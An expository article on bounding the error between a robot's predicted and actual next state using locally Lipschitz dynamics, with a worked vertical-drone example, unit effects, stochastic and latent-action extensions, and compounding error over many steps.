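# Bounding the gap between predicted and actual outcomes with locally Lipschitz dynamics

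## What is being bounded, and what does "locally Lipschitz" mean?

When a robot plans ahead, its controller predicts the state the robot should be in a moment from now and sends the motors an action to bring that state about. The robot often ends up in a different state. A neural network that chooses the action may get it slightly wrong, or the motors may deliver a little less than the controller commanded. Anyone who has to vouch for such a robot before it flies or walks near people wants to know how far from the predicted state it can end up in the worst case.

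A one-kilogram drone is at rest in the air. Its controller predicts that 12 newtons of thrust will have it climbing at about 0.11 metres per second a twentieth of a second later. The motors give 11 newtons instead, and the drone climbs at about 0.06. An error of one newton in the action has changed the outcome by 0.05 metres per second. If the ratio of outcome error to thrust error is never higher than this for any state and thrust the drone can meet, then a limit on the error in thrust also limits the error in the outcome. A guaranteed upper limit on this ratio is called a Lipschitz constant.

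The state s is the list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, here the drone's height and vertical speed. The action a is whatever the controller can set, here the thrust. The dynamics f are the true rule that maps the current state and action to the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A policy is a rule, programmed or learned, that picks an action for each state. The predicted state ŝ′ is the next state according to a model or plan. The intended action a\* is the action that would lead to the predicted state, or as close to it as possible, and the executed action â is the one the robot applies.

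The action error ε is an upper bound on the distance between â and a\*. The state error ‖s′ − ŝ′‖ is the distance between the state reached and the state predicted, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Lipschitz continuity connects these two distances.

### One constant for a region, or one for each neighbourhood

A function f is Lipschitz on a region if there is a number L such that

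‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y in the region. For a function of one variable this means that no straight line between two points of the graph is steeper than L. Any number larger than L then works too, so people who speak of "the" Lipschitz constant mean either the smallest one or simply the one they have.

Locally Lipschitz is a weaker condition. *General existence theorems*, a course page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines it as requiring only that each point have a neighbourhood on which the Lipschitz bound holds with some constant. The size of the neighbourhood and the constant may both change from point to point.

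The function a² is locally Lipschitz but not globally Lipschitz. Since |a² − b²| = |a + b| |a − b|, the difference in outputs is |a + b| times the difference in inputs. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, that factor is at most 2, so the constant is 2. If they lie between −10 and 10, the constant is 20. No constant works on the whole line, because a step from a to a + 1 changes the output by 2a + 1, which grows without limit. But a constant exists around any given point. Within a distance r of a = 5, for example, 10 + 2r works, which is 12 for r = 1 and 20 for r = 5. This dependence on r matters for robots because a constant that holds for small action errors may be too small for large ones. The local radius r is the largest action error for which a stated constant is valid.

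A continuous function is not always locally Lipschitz. The function √|a| is continuous, but near zero it is too steep for any constant. Moving a from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, and moving it from 0 to 0.00000001 gives a ratio of 10,000. Lipschitz functions don't have to be smooth, though. The absolute value |a| has a corner at zero, but it is Lipschitz everywhere with constant 1.

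A different constant at every point would be awkward to work with, but a locally Lipschitz function has one finite constant on any compact set, which in finite-dimensional space means a set that is bounded and includes its boundary. Every point of the set has a neighbourhood with its own constant, and because the set is compact, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. There is also some distance d > 0 such that any two points of the set closer than d share one of these neighbourhoods, so the largest of the finitely many constants, L, works for those pairs. For points at least d apart, the ratio of output change to input change is at most D/d, where D is the most the function's values differ on the set. D is finite because the function is continuous and the set is compact. The larger of L and D/d therefore works for every pair.

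The argument works for compact sets of any shape. Mathlib's *Lipschitz continuous functions*, part of a library of computer-checked mathematics, contains the theorem in this general form. The set must include its boundary, though. The function 1/a is locally Lipschitz on the interval 0 < a ≤ 1, which leaves out its endpoint at zero, but no single Lipschitz constant works on the whole interval.

For robots, a compact set is usually available, because motors have limits and an engineer can specify the range of heights or speeds in which a controller has to work. The theorem guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant on that set, but the constant may be too large to be useful. For example, the constant of a² on |a| ≤ 1000 is 2000.

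### Getting the number from derivatives

Where f is differentiable, the Lipschitz constant comes from its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, states that if the norm of the Jacobian is at most L throughout a convex region, then L is a Lipschitz constant there. A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

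The proof that NTNU gives is short enough to follow in words. Walk in a straight line from y to x and add up the small changes in f on the way. The total is

f(x) − f(y) = [ ∫₀¹ Df(y + t(x − y)) dt ] (x − y),

where Df is the Jacobian. The bracket is the average Jacobian along the walk. An average cannot stretch a vector by more than the largest stretch among the matrices that go into it, and the inequality follows. For a² the derivative is 2a, whose largest size is 2 on |a| ≤ 1 and 20 on |a| ≤ 10, as before.

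Using the largest size of the derivative as the Lipschitz constant can fail when the region is not convex. Suppose a function equals 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and equals 1 on the interval from 1.1 to 2, and the region excludes the gap between them. The derivative is zero throughout the region, so the rule would give a constant of zero. But the points 1 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the true constant is 10. The rule fails because the segment between these points passes through the gap, where the derivative was not checked.

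### Separate constants for action and state

The dynamics have two inputs, and a small change in one may be much more harmful than a small change in the other. It is therefore usual to state two inequalities, each with one input held fixed:

‖f(s, a₁) − f(s, a₂)‖ ≤ L_a ‖a₁ − a₂‖

‖f(s₁, a) − f(s₂, a)‖ ≤ L_s ‖s₁ − s₂‖

L_a is the action constant and L_s is the state constant. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) assume that both exist on a compact set of states and actions. The existence of one doesn't imply the existence of the other. For example, if s′ = s + √|a|, the state constant is 1 but there is no action constant near a = 0. Swapping s and a on the right-hand side gives a system with an action constant of 1 but no state constant near s = 0.

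The action constant converts an action error into a state error in a single step, but some older theory lacks it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses a discrete set of actions and requires continuity only in the state, with one constant that holds for every action. That constant doesn't apply to a slightly wrong action, because there is no distance between "left" and "right" to multiply it by. It becomes useful over several steps, when the robot starts from a slightly wrong state.

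Papers also differ in what f outputs. In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), which also assumes separate constants L_s and L_a, f gives the rate of change of the state in continuous time. The model in *CCIL* (2023), an imitation learning method for robots, predicts the change in state over one step rather than the next state. These conventions give different constants for the same robot, so a constant from one paper can be badly wrong in another's formula.

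### A drone that moves only up and down

Alsmeier and colleagues include a two-dimensional test case that is simple enough to check by hand. The state is the drone's height z, in metres, and its vertical speed v, in metres per second. The action a is the thrust in newtons, the mass m is 1 kg and the time step is 0.05 s. Leaving out a small random disturbance, the dynamics are

z′ = z + 0.05 v

v′ = v + 0.05 (−9.81 − 0.0001 v³ + a/m).

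The next height is the current height plus the distance covered at the current speed. The next speed depends on gravity, thrust, and a drag term that grows with the cube of the speed. Heights range from −20 to 40 m, speeds from −25 to 25 m/s, and thrust from −30 to 30 N. The published constants are L_a = 0.05 and L_s = 1.05.

The action constant is 0.05. Thrust enters only the second line, where with m = 1 kg each extra newton adds 0.05/m = 0.05 to the next speed. The increase is the same for any state and any size of error, so the local radius is unlimited in this model. Doubling the mass or halving the time step would halve the constant.

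The state constant comes from the Jacobian with respect to (z, v), whose rows are (1, 0.05) and (0, 1 − 0.000015 v²). Within the speed limits, the last entry stays between about 0.991 and 1, and the norm is largest at v = 0. There the matrix is the identity plus a single off-diagonal entry of 0.05, so its norm is at most 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. This bound is safe but not the smallest possible, because in the Euclidean norm the matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 1.025.

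The speed limits are necessary because the last entry keeps growing in size as v increases. At v = 1000 m/s, a speed no drone will reach, it would be −14. The model is therefore locally but not globally Lipschitz in the state, for the same reason that a² is, but it is globally Lipschitz in the action.

The drone's Lipschitz constants also depend on what f stands for. If f were the change in state over one step, the action constant would still be 0.05, but the smallest state constant would fall from 1.025 to about 0.051. If f were the rate of change, the action constant would be 1.

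### Norms and units

A Lipschitz constant compares two lengths, so it depends on how we measure length. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared components, and the maximum norm takes the largest component in absolute value. Alsmeier and colleagues allow any norm in this family and note that the choice can make a bound more or less conservative. The effect is modest when the number of dimensions is fixed and small. For the drone's two-number state, the Euclidean norm is at most √2 times the maximum norm.

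Units can do far more damage. The drone's state mixes metres with metres per second, and a Euclidean distance between two states adds the squares of both. Somebody has to decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second, and writing the numbers down in particular units makes that decision silently. For the drone the Euclidean constants come out like this:

| Height | Speed | Thrust | L_a | Smallest L_s |
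|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | m/s | N | 0.05 | 1.025 |
| m | m/s | kN | 50 | 1.025 |
| cm | cm/s | N | 5 | 1.025 |
| cm | m/s | N | 0.05 | 5.19 |

The physics is identical in all four rows. The changes in the second and third rows are harmless because the action error or the state error changes units along with the constant. But in the fourth row, height counts a hundred times as much relative to speed, and the state constant is five times as large.

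Roboticists met this problem in arms that combine rotating and sliding joints. *Choosing the Correct Generalized Inverse for the Numerical Solution* (2023) lists the Jacobian of one such arm in metres, decimetres, centimetres and millimetres. An entry of −1.8026 in metres becomes −1802.6 in millimetres, while the entries for the sliding joint stay the same. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems* (2018) reports simulations in which a standard least-squares method sent the same robot to different configurations depending on the units, because the units determine how much each component adds to the total error. A sensible remedy for error bounds is to scale each component by the error that would matter in practice, and to report the scaling with the constant.

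### The world's constant and the network's

For the drone, both constants come straight from known equations. Most robots that learn have no such equations, only a neural network trained to imitate the dynamics. A bound on where the robot actually ends up after a wrong action still needs the constant of the true dynamics f, which is a different quantity from the network's constant. Asadi and colleagues give the two constants different symbols. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) also distinguishes the unknown true dynamics from their approximation, and sets aside a second batch of real transitions for estimating a Lipschitz constant. How reliable such estimates are is a separate question.

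A network can be smooth because its designers made it so. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) train models of a four-legged robot and set the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant themselves. The robot's true motion changes very abruptly when its feet strike the ground. Moore et al. smooth those changes on purpose because their planner needs well-behaved derivatives, and they say the smoothing serves the planner rather than physical accuracy. They tried several limits and found that moderate ones gave the best control. Because the limit was chosen to suit the planner, it is not evidence of how abruptly the real robot's motion changes at contact.

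Training can also unintentionally make a network smoother than the system it models. *ContactNets* (2020), a study of learned contact dynamics, fitted an ordinary network to noisy data from a one-dimensional impact. Stopping the training early to avoid overfitting produced a smooth curve that missed important features of the true system. Conversely, Moore and colleagues report that standard networks often add abrupt changes that the physics does not contain. So the size of a network's Lipschitz constant does not show how abruptly the real system changes.

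*CCIL* fits a model that is as locally continuous as the demonstration data permit. Where the data appear to jump, it discards the region instead of smoothing over the jump, and so generates no training labels there.

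## How does an error in the action become an error in the next state?

The robot applies the action â and arrives at f(s, â), while the prediction was ŝ′. To compare the two, consider a third state, f(s, a\*), which the robot would have reached with the intended action. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third point (this is the triangle inequality), so

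‖f(s, â) − ŝ′‖ ≤ ‖f(s, â) − f(s, a\*)‖ + ‖f(s, a\*) − ŝ′‖.

In the first distance on the right, the starting state is the same and only the action differs. It is therefore at most L_a times the action error, as long as that error is within the local radius r. The other distance is the realization error δ, the amount by which even the intended action would miss the prediction. So if ‖â − a\*‖ ≤ ε ≤ r, then

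‖f(s, â) − ŝ′‖ ≤ L_a ε + δ.

The drone's controller predicts that 12 newtons of thrust will take it from rest to a climb of 0.11 m/s. If the motors give 9 newtons instead, the drone sinks at 0.04 m/s. The two velocities differ by 0.15 m/s, which is L_a times the thrust error, 0.05 × 3. The bound is exact here because each newton changes the next velocity by the same amount and because 12 newtons would have produced the predicted state.

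Suppose the plan also has the drone 0.01 m higher after this step. In the model, the next height depends only on the current height and speed, so a drone at rest stays at the same height for one step whatever the motors do, and δ is 0.01. With the same 3 N error, the bound is 0.16. The actual distance is √(0.15² + 0.01²), or about 0.1503. The bound is larger because it adds the speed error and the height error as if they were in the same direction.

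Control engineers often use the inequality with δ = 0. Alsmeier and colleagues train a network to imitate a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimizes a sequence of future actions and applies the first. Their predicted next state is the one the original controller's action would produce under the true dynamics, so only the L_a ε term remains. They treat this term as an external disturbance to the state and design the controller to tolerate disturbances of that size. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) had assumed the same inequality in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, calling it local Lipschitz continuity, although they use one constant for all permitted states and actions.

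The intended action has to come from the true dynamics rather than a learned model of them. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports an experiment that held a starting state and a recorded future fixed while varying the action given to the model. Some nearby actions had a lower prediction error than the action that had produced that future, yet led to a worse physical result in the simulator. Measuring ε from the action with the lowest prediction error may therefore use the wrong reference point.

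### A wrong starting state

The derivation assumes that the robot is in the state from which the controller planned. If the controller planned from an estimate ŝ and the true state is s, the detour gets one more leg, from f(s, a\*) to f(ŝ, a\*), and the state constant limits its length:

‖f(s, â) − ŝ′‖ ≤ L_a ε + L_s ‖s − ŝ‖ + δ,

where δ is now the distance from f(ŝ, a\*) to the prediction. A drone whose speed estimate is off by 0.2 m/s has to add 1.05 × 0.2 = 0.21, which is more than the 3 N thrust error contributed. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same action and state terms to compare the trajectories of two policies. The state term is also how errors build up over many steps, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that this growth can be exponential even when the expert and its imitator are both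 Lipschitz.

An accurate sensor reading can still be out of date. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from a sensor measurement until the corresponding control input takes effect. A real robot keeps moving during that time, while many simulators pause until the policy outputs an action. A drone climbing at 5 m/s rises half a metre in 100 milliseconds. If its controller plans from the old height, the state term is 1.05 × 0.5, or about 0.53.

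### Errors beyond the local radius, and why the average misleads

If the dynamics are s′ = s + a² and the intended action is 5, the error in the next state is at most 12 times the error in the action, for action errors up to r = 1. If the robot applies 8 instead, the formula gives a bound of 12 × 3 = 36, but the actual next state differs from the predicted one by 64 − 25 = 39. The bound fails because the action error is 3, and the constant 12 is only guaranteed for errors up to 1.

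The failure can be much larger when the outcome changes abruptly just beyond the radius. Suppose a robot arm sets a cup on a table with the cup's centre 2 cm from the edge, and the whole placement counts as one step of the dynamics. An error of less than 2 cm shifts the cup by the same distance, so L_a = 1 within that radius. An error of 3 cm towards the edge puts the cup on the floor, 80 cm from its planned position.

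This is why a small average action error is not enough. Let D be the largest possible distance between the state reached and the state predicted. Each placement with an error inside the radius contributes at most L_a times its error, plus δ. Each of the others contributes at most D. Averaging over all placements gives

mean state error ≤ L_a × (mean action error inside r) + D × P(‖â − a\*‖ > r) + δ,

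where errors beyond r count as zero in the first mean and P is a probability.

Suppose a policy is off by 0.2 cm in 99% of placements and by 3 cm towards the edge in the other 1%, where the cup falls and the state error is 80 cm. Its mean action error is 0.228 cm. Multiplying by L_a suggests a mean state error of 0.23 cm, but the true mean is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 80, or about 1 cm, mostly from the dropped cups. A second policy is off by 0.5 cm every time and never drops a cup, so its mean state error is about half that of the first. Choosing by mean action error would still favour the first policy, because the second policy's is more than twice as large.

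If we know only the mean action error, we can still loosely bound the share of errors above r. By Markov's inequality, it is at most the mean error divided by r. For the first policy, this allows up to 11.4% of placements to miss the table and raises the bound on the mean state error to about 9.3 cm. Imitation learning also commonly minimizes an average, the mean squared difference between the expert's action and the imitator's, as Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) note in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*. We therefore have to check separately how often the error exceeds r.

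For the drone model, the action constant holds for errors of any size, so there is no tail term, and a limit on the mean action error also limits the mean state error. A limit on the mean does not limit the error at the worst step, so Hertneck and colleagues count a test trajectory as good only if the action error stays within the tolerated limit at every state along it.

### Predictions that no action can reach

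Even the best action leaves an error of δ. The drone's motors give at most 30 N of thrust, so one step after starting from rest, it can climb at no more than 0.05 × (30 − 9.81), or about 1.01 m/s. If the plan predicts 2 m/s, the best action is full thrust, and the drone still falls short by 0.99 m/s.

*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) describes generated videos meant to serve as plans for Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. In some of them, objects teleport or violate rigid-body physics. An inverse dynamics model, which infers the action needed to get from one state to another, cannot infer a correct action for such a transition, because none exists. The paper's method uses a model of how states respond to actions to search for a feasible sequence guided by the video, and it consistently outperformed inverse dynamics. The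 robot can then follow the repaired plan closely, but that plan still differs from the original video.

Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*, derived a bound that accounts for this kind of error. They adapt a policy from one simulated robot to an altered one, for example a running robot with 1.5 times the mass. They assume that for every state and action of the original robot, some action of the altered robot has nearly the same distribution of next states, and they call the remaining difference ε_{s,a}. When the set of actions is finite, their bound on the mismatch has one term that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds of training and another that is the average of ε_{s,a}. The second term need not shrink as T grows, because training can improve the choice of action but cannot change what the altered robot is able to do. The bound therefore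 does not guarantee that training will close the gap.

### Commands that the motors do not carry out

The action error must cover the whole difference between a\* and what the motors deliver. If the policy's command is within 1 N of the intended thrust and the motors are within 2 N of the command, ε is 3 N. If the command is 34 N but the motors can deliver at most 30 N, this saturation adds an error of 4 N, which causes an error of 0.2 m/s in the drone's next speed. Besides saturation, *Physical AI* (2026) lists dead zones (small commands that produce no response), limited motor bandwidth and errors in tracking a requested torque.

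On many robots, the policy outputs target positions for the joints, and a simple built-in controller drives the joints towards them. *APEX* (2026) explains that such a controller inevitably lags when it has neither a model of the robot nor the desired velocities and accelerations, and that users of commercial arms often cannot change it. *HWAM* (2026) measured the gap between commanded and reached joint angles on two robots. The gap averaged 4.42 degrees on a mobile humanoid and 0.65 degrees on ALOHA, a stationary two-armed robot. Even when the commands were nearly constant, the averages were 2.89 and 0.40 degrees. With a 60 cm arm, a shoulder error of 4.42 degrees moves the hand by 4.6 cm, and an error of 0.65 degrees moves it by 0.7 cm. None of these averages can serve as ε, because ε has to cover the largest error.

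Delay also adds to the action error, because the motors keep applying an older command until the new one arrives. If the drone's thrust command changes by at most 2 N per step, a three-step delay can cause a thrust error of 6 N, and thus a velocity error of 0.3 m/s. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) describes a test that replays the same commands from the same simulated states with delays of zero to three steps and measures how far the applied actions diverge from the commands. It also tests planners that are given the commands still waiting in the actuator's buffer.

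An engineer can instead define the action as the command and include the motors in f. Tracking errors then no longer count towards ε, but L_a has to cover the motors and the robot together, and the state has to include any pending commands. Either definition is valid if the engineer uses it throughout.

### Different actions with the same outcome

The inequality does not hold in reverse, because different actions can lead to the same next state. Suppose the drone has two rotors whose thrusts add up. Thrusts of 6 and 6 N produce the same climb as thrusts of 5 and 7 N, so the state error between them is zero while the action error is √2 N. According to *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019), a transition determines its action only if the dynamics are injective in the action, meaning that different actions always have different outcomes. Song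 and colleagues add that an inverse model is generally not well defined until we know which policy produced the data, since the policy determines which of the possible actions is most likely.

Exact injectivity is still too weak to bound the action error. If s′ = s + a³, every action has its own outcome, but actions of 0 and 0.1 lead to states only 0.001 apart. What we need is a lower Lipschitz bound, a number ℓ > 0 such that

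‖f(s, a₁) − f(s, a₂)‖ ≥ ℓ ‖a₁ − a₂‖.

Then the action error is at most (state error + δ)/ℓ. For the drone with a single thrust, ℓ and L_a are both 0.05. If δ = 0 and the speed is within 0.01 m/s of the prediction, the thrust is within 0.2 N of the intended one.

In a simulated task with a cube, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, found at least two clearly different sequences of three actions that reached the same outcome, within a tolerance, for 95% of the outcomes they sampled. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) proves that in deterministic robot tasks the disagreement between the expert's inverse dynamics and the imitator's approaches zero. The two results are compatible because Ki and colleagues compare sequences instead of single actions, look only at positions, and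 accept outcomes that are close but not identical.

The original bound can be tighter when several actions produce the predicted state, because any of them can serve as a\* and ε only has to cover the distance to the nearest one. For example, if the plan sets both rotors of the two-rotor drone to 6 N and the drone applies 5 and 7.2 N, the applied pair is 1.56 N from the planned pair. But 4.9 and 7.1 N would also have produced the predicted climb, and that pair is only 0.14 N away. The drone's action constant is about 0.071, so using the nearer pair lowers the bound from 0.11 to 0.01 m/s, which equals the true state error.

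### Random outcomes

When gusts of wind move the drone, the same action can lead to different next states, so the prediction is a probability distribution and we need a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When both outcomes are certain, W is the ordinary distance between them.

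Write P(· | s, a) for the distribution of the next state and P̂ for the predicted distribution. If W(P(· | s, a₁), P(· | s, a₂)) ≤ L_a ‖a₁ − a₂‖, the same detour as before gives

W(P(· | s, â), P̂) ≤ L_a ε + δ, with δ = W(P(· | s, a\*), P̂).

Maran and colleagues assume that the Wasserstein distance W between two next-state distributions is at most a constant times the sum of the state and action distances. If a gust adds a random amount to the drone's speed, independent of thrust, then losing 3 N of thrust shifts the whole speed distribution by 0.15 m/s, so W is 0.15 m/s, the same as without wind. When the policy is also random, the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions replaces the action error ε. This works because applying a Lipschitz function multiplies the Wasserstein distance by at most the function's Lipschitz constant, as *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*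 (2022) proves.

Wasserstein distance is an average, so a small value doesn't rule out a rare but large error. For example, a 1% chance of finding the cup 80 cm away adds only 0.8 cm to the distance.

Much of the older theory instead uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If one distribution puts all its probability on a speed of 0.110 m/s and another puts all of it on 0.109 m/s, their total variation is 1, the maximum, just as it would be if the second speed were −5 m/s. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an environment that randomly adds or subtracts c₁ and a model that randomly adds or subtracts c₂. When the possible outcomes don't overlap, total variation is 1 no matter how close c₁ and c₂ are, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|. Maran and colleagues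 show the same problem for actions. If an imitator always differs from a deterministic expert by some tiny amount, its mean squared error is tiny but its total variation is 1, so a bound in total variation is no smaller for this imitator than for one whose actions are far from the expert's.

### Using the slope as well as its upper limit

L_a is the steepest response in any direction anywhere in the region. If we know the Jacobian J of f with respect to the action at a\*, we can say more:

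‖f(s, â) − ŝ′‖ ≤ ‖J(â − a\*)‖ + (κ/2) ‖â − a\*‖² + δ.

κ is a Lipschitz constant for the Jacobian, so it bounds how quickly the slope changes. The squared term accounts for the curvature that a straight-line approximation misses. For the two-rotor drone, κ is zero and J multiplies the sum of the two thrust errors by 0.05. When the rotors are off by −1 and +1.2 N, the errors mostly cancel and the bound is 0.01 m/s, without a search for a closer a\*.

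The gain is larger still when the deviation is deliberate, because a model can then predict its effect instead of treating all of it as error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models*, use this to correct the actions of a trained policy without retraining it. Their model predicts a nominal trajectory Z̄, which should follow if the robot makes no correction, and a matrix F that gives the change in the trajectory for each small correction. They prove that for a sequence of corrections ΔA within a radius r, the prediction Z̄ + FΔA misses the true trajectory by at most

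e₀ + e_F ‖ΔA‖ + (κ/2) ‖ΔA‖²,

where e₀ is the error of the nominal trajectory and e_F is the error of F as an estimate of the true Jacobian at zero correction. The proof expands the true response around zero correction and applies the triangle inequality. L_a has disappeared, and the size of the correction now multiplies only the error in the slope. For s′ = s + a² at a = 5, the slope is 10 and κ is 2. Raising the action by 1 changes the state by 11, and the straight-line prediction of 10 is off by 1. The Lipschitz bound with L_a = 12 would allow a change of up to 12 in either direction.

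On four simulated tasks, the corrections raised average success from 27% to 57%. In Push-T, the model's error eight steps ahead was 1.06 pixels for the uncorrected block position and 0.62 pixels for the change that corrections caused. Computing the slope by differentiating the nominal prediction reduced the second error slightly, to 0.54 pixels, but average success over the four tasks was about the same and each correction took more than four times as long. The theorem requires the response to be smooth within the radius, and contact can violate this condition. Wang and colleagues use the theorem to guide training and do not estimate κ or r for their tasks, so they have no guaranteed bound on the error in pixels.

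A small e₀ does not imply a small e_F. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) compared a model trained on data with noise added to the actions with one trained by imitation learning. Both models predicted states about equally well, but the noise-trained model predicted sensitivity to actions about 16% more accurately in a pushing task and about 48% more accurately in a peg task. Demonstrations contain few off-course actions from which a model could learn this sensitivity.

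### Realization error when the actions are learned from video

Videos of robots show what happened but usually not which commands caused it. A latent action model learns codes to stand in for the missing commands. An inverse model I assigns a code z = I(s, s′) to each observed transition, and a forward model F predicts the next state F(s, z) from the current state and the code. A policy then chooses codes, and a decoder trained on a small amount of labelled data turns them into motor commands.

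A policy can choose a code that stands for an outcome the robot cannot reach from its current state. Ki and colleagues define the realization error of a code z in state s as the distance from z to the nearest code of any reachable outcome. This is δ measured between codes instead of between states. To convert it, suppose that the robot reaches s′, that F has Lipschitz constant L_F in the code, and that F reproduces every reachable outcome to within e. Then

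‖F(s, z) − s′‖ ≤ L_F ‖z − I(s, s′)‖ + e.

The average distance between the chosen code and the code of the actual outcome is the realization error plus any error the decoder adds by picking a worse command than the best available. L_F describes the network rather than the world, and e accounts for the difference between the network and the world.

Ki and colleagues use this one-step bound to derive a limit on the gap between the return the forward model predicts and the return the robot receives. The return is the sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With the models and constants fixed, the limit grows linearly with the realization error of the chosen codes, so halving that error halves its contribution to the limit.

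Their other bound, which uses total variation, does not get smaller with such an improvement. With deterministic dynamics, any miss counts as a mismatch of 1, whether it is a millimetre or a metre. If that happens at every step, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the transition term alone is 2 × 0.99/0.01² = 19,800. The returns lie between −100 and 100, so they cannot differ by more than 200.

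The new bound holds only if rewards and values change at a limited rate with the state. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the result is only qualitative for their own tasks. Their experiments show that unreachable codes are common. They took codes that the robot could realize in one state and searched for commands that would realize them in other states. In 73% of cases, the error stayed above a threshold of 3.14, which they set from the errors of similar searches. A much larger search lowered the overall error from 4.12 to 3.51, still above the threshold. Since a search can miss the best command, the true realization error may be lower.

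## What happens to the error over many steps?

After one step with the wrong thrust, the drone is slightly off its plan, and the next step starts from there. That step adds a new error, and the dynamics enlarge or shrink the old one. Roboticists call the resulting growth compounding error.

Let e(t) be the state error after t steps of a plan. The bound for a wrong starting state applies at every step, with e(t) as the distance between the true state and the planned one. If the plan obeys the true dynamics, δ is zero and

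e(t+1) ≤ L_s e(t) + L_a ε.

A robot that starts exactly on its plan has e(0) = 0. Its error is at most L_a ε after one step, L_a ε (1 + L_s) after two and L_a ε (1 + L_s + L_s²) after three. In general,

e(t) ≤ L_a ε (1 + L_s + L_s² + … + L_sᵗ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets equals (L_sᵗ − 1)/(L_s − 1), or t when L_s = 1. If the plan is not quite feasible, the factor in front of the brackets becomes L_a ε + δ instead of L_a ε. An initial error e(0) adds L_sᵗ e(0) to the bound.

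When L_s is below 1, the bound never exceeds L_a ε/(1 − L_s), however long the robot runs. When L_s is 1, the bound grows by the same amount at every step, and when L_s is above 1 it grows exponentially. For L_a ε = 0.15, the drone's value for a thrust error of 3 N, the bound comes out like this:

| L_s | 10 steps | 29 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.35 | 15 |
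| 1.0253 | 1.68 | 6.31 | 66 |
| 1.05 | 1.89 | 9.35 | 392 |
| 1.2 | 3.89 | 148 | 62 million |

Suppose the motors deliver 3 N too little for 29 steps, about a second and a half. The published state constant of 1.05 gives an error bound of 9.35, and the smallest Euclidean constant, about 1.025, gives 6.31. If we ignore drag, we can compute the error exactly. The speed error grows by 0.15 m/s per step and reaches 4.35 m/s. The height error is 0.05 times the sum of the earlier speed errors, or 3.05 m. The Euclidean length of the combined error is 5.31. No other sequence of thrust errors up to 3 N gives a larger error, because errors of the same sign add up in both coordinates.

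At 29 steps, the two bounds are 76% and 19% too high. At 100 steps, the true worst case is 40, while the bounds are 392 and 66. The true error grows roughly with the square of time, but a bound with any Lipschitz constant above 1 grows exponentially and eventually overtakes it. Alsmeier and colleagues use the same geometric sum to decide how far their planner must stay from its limits, and they note that this margin can grow with the planning horizon.

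Asadi and colleagues proved the Wasserstein version of this bound for reinforcement learning. They feed the same actions to a learned model and to the real environment, and assume that each one-step prediction is within Δ of the truth for every state and action. After n steps, the two state distributions are at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) apart, where K is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants with respect to the state. The smaller constant is enough because the proof can apply the triangle inequality through either the model's prediction from the true distribution or the true outcome from the model's distribution. If the environment's constant is 1.2 and the model's is 1, the bound after 29 steps is 29Δ instead of 984Δ. A smoother model therefore tightens the bound, provided that the smoothing does not make Δ much larger.

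### Staying where the constant holds

The recursion uses L_s at every step, so both the planned and the true state have to lie in the region where L_s is valid. We can check the planned states in advance, but we have to prove that the true states stay in the region because we don't yet know where the robot will go.

The proof is by induction. Suppose every planned state is at least a distance R inside the region and the action error stays within the local radius r throughout. Write B(t) for the bound on the state error after t steps. The true and planned states coincide at the start. If the true state at step t is within B(t) of the planned state and B(t) is at most R, then the true state is still in the region. The Lipschitz constants therefore apply to the next step, and the next error is at most L_s B(t) + L_a ε, which is B(t+1). We can repeat this until B exceeds R. The bound still holds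 at the first step where that happens, but this argument doesn't bound the error at later steps.

In the system s′ = s² + a, a plan can stay at s = 0 by choosing a = 0. On the region |s| ≤ 0.4, the state constant is 0.8 and the action constant is 1. With an action error of 0.05, the bound never exceeds 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the state provably stays in the region. With an action error of 0.3, the bound is 0.3 after one step and 0.54 after two. Since 0.54 is greater than 0.4, the state may have left the region, and the constant 0.8 can no longer be relied on. Using it anyway would give a limit of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 on the error, but if the action error is +0.3 at every step, the true state passes 2 at step 12 and 26 at step 14.

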